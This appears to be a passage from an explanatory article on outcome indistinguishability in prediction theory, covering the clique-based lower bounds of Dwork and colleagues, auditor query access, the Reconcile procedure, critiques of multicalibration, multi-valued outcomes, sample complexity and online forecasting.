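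A predictor that passes against all m distinguishers can be used to count the largest cliques in any network with little extra work, so it must take nearly as long to run as counting those cliques does. Dwork and colleagues assume that counting k-cliques takes time n^Ω(k), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. Under this assumption, since m is 1/(100ε), a passing predictor for this population needs time n^Ω(1/ε), even though each distinguisher runs in time about n³. No passing predictor for this population can be much faster than computing p* itself.

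This lower bound does not match the upper bound, so the computation a predictor needs could be anywhere between them. For distinguishers of polynomial size, the procedure gives a predictor of size n^O(1/ε²), whose exponent grows like 1/ε², while the exponent in the lower bound grows like 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, the lower bound comes from ten groups, while the procedure may need 333,333 rounds.

### Is clique counting still believed to be hard?

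The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an important reason to believe the assumption when Dwork and colleagues wrote their paper. It holds that deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, a problem called 3-SAT, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An algorithm for finding k-cliques would have refuted the hypothesis if the exponent in its running time grew more slowly than k.

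OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The improvement is tiny in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. But the hypothesis can no longer support the clique assumption, because it was about growth in the limit.

The refutation does not by itself give a faster way to count cliques, but one soon followed. *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026) reports that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Zamir can count k-cliques in time n^((ω/3 − c)k) for every large enough k, where n^ω is roughly the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices and c is a small positive constant. The best earlier method took about n^(ωk/3), which many researchers had conjectured was optimal.

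Dwork and colleagues had used that conjecture for their most precise lower bound, which therefore no longer holds for large k. Their main lower bound assumes only that the exponent is proportional to k, which is still true of the new algorithm. That assumption has not been refuted, but it now has much less support. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives an algorithm that refutes a related conjecture about cliques in hypergraphs, where each edge can join more than two points.

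The proof would still be useful if the assumption failed, because it turns any lower bound on clique counting into a nearly equal lower bound for predictors. If the exponent for clique counting grew without limit but more slowly than k, the predictor's exponent would still grow without limit as ε shrank, so no single polynomial could bound the predictor's running time for every tolerance.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that does not involve cliques and assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. This is a much weaker assumption, and the new algorithms do not cast doubt on it. If it holds, there is a population and a set of fast distinguishers with query access for which no polynomial-time predictor passes. The example is less natural, however, because Nature's outcomes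 take exponential time to compute and the tolerance has to shrink as the records get longer. In the clique version, the tolerance stays fixed and Nature's outcomes take only polynomial time for any fixed m.

### Do auditors need to query the program?

Courts in the United States often use risk-prediction programs, and auditors might be given only a program's past predictions. Dwork and colleagues argue that their lower bound gives the first scientific grounds for letting auditors query the program itself.

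The bound does show that queries can matter. In the clique population, with enough groups, some fairly small predictor passes against every distinguisher of a given size that sees only the prediction for the sampled individual, but fails against one of similar size that can make queries. An auditor with limited computing power may therefore need query access to find a flaw.

But the theorem proves only that such populations exist. The clique population is artificial, since the outcomes in each group are built to help compute those in the next. The paper gives no evidence that court or medical records have a similar structure. The distinguishers are also designed for this structure, so they query the predictions for the right networks. To use queries this way, a hospital's auditor would have to know how to compute one patient's outcome from the predictions for certain other patients.

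In the proof, queries only save computing time. An auditor with enough time could count the cliques directly and catch the same predictor without queries. Failing the audit would not show that the developer was careless, because if clique counting is hard, every fast program fails in this population.

The timing of an auditor's queries also matters. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 invented defendants through a program, records one bit about each, and then examines real cases with their predictions. Like the lunchtime board, the agency gains nothing from its queries beyond what sample access provides, whatever the 1,000 recorded bits are. Protecting against every possible record doesn't require a larger predictor, because the bound of O(s/ε²) depends on the size of the distinguishers, not their number. The lower bound is therefore a reason to let auditors choose new queries while they examine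 individual cases, but not a reason to run a fixed set of test cases in advance.

Auditors may want queries for other reasons, such as checking whether changing a defendant's recorded race changes the prediction. Outcome indistinguishability allows the prediction to change unless this leads to a detectable mismatch with real outcomes, so this kind of audit has to be justified by a different standard of fairness.

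## What does passing the test show about Nature?

A predictor can pass the test without being close to p*. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore produce a wrong model that no efficient inspection will expose. One example is the constant prediction of 1/2 in the hidden-halves population.

Dwork and colleagues compare this with pseudorandomness, where a simple deterministic program can replace truly random bits. In OI, weighted coin flips can replace a Nature that follows complicated deterministic laws. They conclude that trying to recover Nature's true laws from observed outcomes is futile, but that depends on what Nature is like. If an efficient algorithm could tell the two halves apart, we could use it as a distinguisher, and only predictions close to p* would pass.

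If distinguishers had unlimited computation, passing would always mean that p̃ is close to p*. A distinguisher could then have a list of the people whose predictions are too low. For them, it would output 1 when the outcome is 1, and for people whose predictions are too high, it would output 1 when the outcome is 0. Its advantage would be the average distance between p̃ and p*. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that no distinguisher can have a larger advantage.

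Practical tests use much weaker distinguishers. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a test that amounts to checking OI against a distinguisher trained on held-out data. A classifier that passes might still fail against a distinguisher trained on more data.

### When two passing predictors disagree

Two predictors can both pass and still give the same person very different probabilities. In the hidden-halves population, the constant prediction and p* both pass, but they differ by 1/2 for every person. If one predictor would lead a bank to grant a loan and the other to refuse it, the bank seems to have no reason to trust either.

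Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that a large disagreement between two predictors always reveals an error in at least one of them. If their predictions differ by more than ε for a share α of the population, we can split these people into two groups by which predictor gives the higher number. The larger group holds at least α/2 of the population, and the two predictors' averages for it differ by more than ε. The actual rate of outcome 1 in this group must therefore be at least ε/2 away from one of the two averages. We can estimate the rate from new data and shift the less accurate predictor's numbers for the group by its average error. This lowers that predictor's average squared error by at least αε²/8. The procedure, called Reconcile, repeats these steps until the predictions differ by more than ε for less than a share α of the population.

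For example, suppose the first predictor gives a fifth of all patients a 0.7 chance of survival, the second gives them 0.4, and 45 percent of them survive. Reconcile lowers the first predictor's predictions for these patients to 0.45. That predictor's average squared error over all patients falls by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125, and the two predictors now differ by only 0.05 on these patients.

The number of samples is on the order of 1/(α³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how complex the predictors are. With α and ε both 0.1, that is about 100,000 samples. Estimating the outcome rate in a single group of share α would take about 1,000.

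The disagreement also yields a distinguisher, which outputs 1 if a person is in the larger group and has outcome 1. Its advantage against one of the two predictors is at least αε/4. When the tolerance is smaller than this, both predictors can pass only if the class does not contain this distinguisher. That can easily happen, because the distinguisher has to evaluate both predictors to decide who is in the group.

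Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, because it stops when the two predictors agree, even if both are far from p*. Two hospitals that both predict 1/2 in the hidden-halves population have nothing to reconcile, and their error is discovered only if someone proposes a better predictor. So they also design "contestable" models, which anyone can challenge by naming a group for which the predictions are wrong. A single data set can handle a number of challenges that is exponential in its size.

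Researchers often find equally accurate models whose predictions differ for many people. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens because researchers choose models from a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited depth. The corrected model may be outside that class.

Reconcile may still leave disagreements about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1 percent for whom two reconciled predictors disagree. Agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable prediction. Either may be fair to Kasey, but Kasey's risk remains unknown.

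Even a small disagreement can matter when a decision depends on a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5, predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Du and colleagues extended the procedure in 2024 so that the predictors also agree on the best action for each person.

### What does the number mean for one person?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu argues that calibration within groups does not settle what anyone's score means, because each person belongs to many groups. In one example, a program gives everyone a score of 8, meaning a risk of 80 percent. The event happens to 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of 20-year-olds, but to only 67.5 percent of women. Among white 20-year-old women like Emily, the rate is 70 percent. The program is calibrated by race and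 by age, but we can't tell from this which figure is Emily's risk.

Adding women as a group would expose this program. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for women with outcome 1 has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. But any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated for some group. Roth and colleagues connected multicalibration with the reference-class problem. Hu replies that multicalibration may make individual predictions more accurate but does not ensure that equal scores mean the same thing for different people.

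Dwork and colleagues interpret multicalibration more modestly. If a person receives the prediction v, then in any group in the collection that contains this person, a random member who also receives v has roughly a v chance of outcome 1. This interpretation describes Emily's groups without giving her a probability of her own.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that p* exists for predictions about people. They argue that any supposed true probability depends on which population one has in mind. To illustrate, they trained models to predict income from US census data, some on data from 2017 alone and others on data from 2014 to 2017. For the tuned models, about 10 percent of the predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10 percentage points between the two training periods, although overall accuracy was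 nearly the same.

Höltgen and Williamson also object that the theory behind multicalibration and Reconcile assumes we can keep drawing people from the same distribution, with replacement. In practice, the people whose outcomes we have recorded are not the people whose outcomes we need to predict. Roth and colleagues say their results would hold even if each record listed the position of every molecule in a person's body. Höltgen and Williamson object that no method can guarantee predictions that keep improving for people who have unique records and were not in the training data.

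This objection does not undermine the definition of OI, which does not depend on p*. For a fixed list of people, we can replace the probability that a distinguisher outputs 1 on real outcomes with the fraction of the list on which it does so. Höltgen and Williamson themselves prove, without assuming a distribution, that if a prediction rule comes from a class of limited complexity, its error rate on a large random part of a finite population is usually close to its error rate on the rest. But if they are right about p*, we can no longer describe the correction procedure as moving towards people's true risks.

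Predictions can also change outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses OI to show that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. But such predictions are often undesirable. For instance, a school could make its forecasts come true by no longer helping the students it expects to fail.

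### Why not compare the predictions with p*?

Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, prediction indistinguishability, in which a distinguisher receives a person, the real outcome and either p*(i) or p̃(i). The predictor passes if no distinguisher in the class can determine which of the two numbers it received.

One simple distinguisher makes this standard very demanding. Given an outcome o and a prediction p, it outputs 0 with probability |o − p| and 1 otherwise. Suppose p* is always 0 or 1. The real outcome then always equals p*(i), so the distinguisher always outputs 1 when it receives p*(i). When it receives p̃(i), it outputs 0 with an average probability of

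E[| p*(i) − p̃(i) |].

The distinguisher's advantage is therefore the average distance between p̃ and p*, so a predictor with tolerance ε must be within ε of p* on average. More generally, if p* is within τ of a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, the average distance is at most 4τ + ε. The distinguisher is uninformative if p* is 1/2 for everyone, because the average of |o − p| is then 1/2 for any prediction p.

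No efficient predictor can meet this standard if p* is a pseudorandom function, because its values look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the secret key. Every efficient predictor is then off by about 1/2 on average. No one could run this comparison on real people either, because it requires the true probabilities as input.

### Tests that every Nature must pass

Forecasting researchers judge predictions with tests rather than distinguishers. Each day, Nature chooses a probability of rain, the forecaster announces one, and it either rains or stays dry. A test accepts or rejects the forecasts based on the history of forecasts and outcomes. In 1982, Dawid proposed calibration as a minimum requirement. For every possible Nature, the usual tests must, with high probability, accept forecasts that match Nature's own probabilities.

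This makes the tests easier to pass without knowing anything about Nature. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that for any test, some forecasting method passes at least as often as a truthful forecaster would under the Nature where truthful forecasts pass least often.

Under outcome indistinguishability, by contrast, a predictor passes if the distinguisher outputs 1 about equally often on real and modelled outcomes, so an output of 1 does not itself mean success. Dwork and colleagues describe a distinguisher that estimates the rate of outcome 1 in two groups and outputs 0 with probability equal to the difference. If Nature's rates are equal, the distinguisher outputs 1 on real outcomes, so a passing predictor must also give the two groups about the same average probability. If Nature's rates are 0.9 and 0.2, the distinguisher outputs 1 on real outcomes with probability 0.3, which gives it an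 advantage of 0.7 against a predictor that assigns both groups the same average. Used as a forecasting test, this procedure would wrongly reject a forecaster who truthfully reported the unequal rates.

For tests that accept every Nature with high probability, prediction indistinguishability is equivalent to sample-access OI, up to a factor of 3 in the tolerance. Such a test can check whether the outcomes fit the forecasts, but it accepts p* with real outcomes about as often as p̃ with modelled outcomes. Prediction indistinguishability is feasible for these tests only because they reveal so little about p*.

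Comparing two forecasters can reveal more. Roth and colleagues cite two 2008 papers showing that a test can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one if it examines both together. If one repeatedly predicts 0.3 when the other predicts 0.6, the outcomes on those days will show that at least one is wrong.

### Recording more about each person

A record can identify a person uniquely and still lack the information needed to predict the outcome. Everyone except identical twins has a unique genome, but a person's genome does not determine whether they will repay a loan.

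Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker that their records omit. Carriers have outcome 1 with probability 0.6, and the rest with probability 0.2. Given these records, p* is 0.4 for everyone, and a predictor that gives everyone 0.4 passes against any distinguisher. Once hospitals record the marker, p* becomes 0.6 for carriers and 0.2 for the rest. A distinguisher that outputs 1 only for carriers with outcome 1 now has an advantage of 0.1, so the old predictor fails at any tolerance below 0.1.

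Dwork and colleagues propose starting from the old predictor, adding distinguishers that read the new features, and resuming the correction procedure. If the population stays the same, the total number of corrections stays within the earlier limit of 1/(3ε²) however many features the hospitals add, because each correction lowers the average squared error on real outcomes and recording new features does not raise it.

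### Outcomes with more than two values

A single probability describes the whole distribution of an outcome that is 0 or 1, but not that of a hospital bill or a survival time. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of OI for such outcomes.

In Generative OI, the predictor gives each person a full distribution, and we draw the modelled outcome from it. The distinguisher also receives this distribution. *Beyond Bernoulli* provides a learning algorithm for large discrete sets of outcomes, but its efficiency depends on how one represents the distributions. A simpler predictor might give only the mean and variance of a bell curve. But if the real outcomes are far from a bell curve, some efficient distinguishers will tell them apart from the modelled ones, whatever mean and variance the predictor gives.

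A predictor can also give statistics such as the mean and variance without assuming a shape for the distribution, but then its predictions don't determine how to draw modelled outcomes. Existential OI requires that some choice of distributions with the predicted statistics passes against all the distinguishers at once. Oblivious OI, which is weaker, allows only distinguishers whose chance of outputting 1 depends on the outcome's distribution through the predicted statistics alone, and the choice of distributions can differ between distinguishers.

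Oblivious OI is equivalent to a form of multicalibration, but only for statistics whose value for a group is the average of its members' values, such as the probability of a binary outcome. Variance does not generally average this way. If half a group always has outcome 0 and the other half always has outcome 10, every member's variance is 0 but the group's is 25. Among people with the same mean, however, the group's variance is the average of the members' variances. A method that Jung and colleagues published in 2021 therefore first sorts people by their predicted mean. Dwork and colleagues show that without this step, even Existential OI does not guarantee recovering the variance.

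### How much data does passing require?

OI can require less data than closeness to p* because it is a weaker requirement. Hu and colleagues use the example of a driverless car that has too little data to recognise every obstruction. Its designers could choose distinguishers that detect errors about pedestrians and parked cars but not about leaves. They might then prefer a predictor with an average distance of 0.2 from p* and a largest distinguisher advantage of 0.01 to one for which both are 0.1.

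Dwork and colleagues had proved that, for a finite class of distinguishers, it is enough to have a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of the class's size divided by ε⁴, ignoring smaller factors. Hu and colleagues replace this logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension, which can be finite even for an infinite class. This dimension is roughly the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of high and low values. They also prove a matching lower bound. These results hold for every population and every p*.

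Hu and colleagues also study a case where the learner knows how individuals are distributed and has a set of candidate predictors that includes p*. Here the number of samples the learner needs depends on metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of representatives needed so that every member of a set is within ε of one. The distance between two predictors is the largest advantage that any distinguisher has in telling them apart. The predictors similarly define a distance between distinguishers.

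The upper bound on the number of samples comes from the metric entropy of the distinguishers, because an algorithm can estimate how often a few representative distinguishers output 1 on real outcomes. The lower bound comes from the metric entropy of the predictors. Hu and colleagues prove that the two entropies are close enough that either one determines the number of samples needed, up to factors that depend on ε.

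How much data the learner needs depends on the set of candidates and the set of distinguishers together. Suppose every candidate predicts 0 for half the population and can predict anything for the other half. If the distinguishers examine only the first half, every candidate passes and the learner needs no data. If they can perform every possible check on the second half, the learner has to find p* there almost exactly. The learner can need far more samples when the candidates may not include p* and it only has to do nearly as well as the best of them.

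### Outcomes that arrive one at a time

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. In each round t, the algorithm receives features x_t and produces a distribution over possible outcomes, along with statistics p_t such as its mean. Nature then reveals the outcome y_t, which can be anything. For a distinguisher f, the gap after T rounds is

| Σ E[f(x_t, p_t, y_t)] − Σ E[f(x_t, p_t, ỹ_t)] |,

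where ỹ_t is an outcome drawn from the algorithm's distribution and the averages also cover the algorithm's own random choices.

The algorithm limits this gap to the order of √T, so the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√T. The gap would be about √T even if the real outcomes came from the algorithm's distributions. The guarantee covers some infinite classes of distinguishers, such as all linear functions of a fixed set of features. For these, the bound grows with the size of the coefficients. Farina and Perdomo describe their algorithm as the first to do this efficiently for outcomes that are not binary. Its computing time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

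One application is forecasting rainfall in all 50 US states. The distinguishers check each state's average and the correlations between states, so the forecasts must reflect that a storm in Massachusetts often reaches Rhode Island too. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If the features and the distinguisher's coefficients are both vectors of length at most 1, the bound on the average error for one state is 4√(3/T). After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the bound is still 0.07. For comparison, the example scales rainfall so that if every state had the same amount, that amount could be at most 0.14.

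Farina and Perdomo's setting has no underlying distribution, so they do not claim that their predicted distributions are close to the truth. Their guarantee covers averages over past rounds. Like calibration, it does not ensure that the next forecast will be informative.
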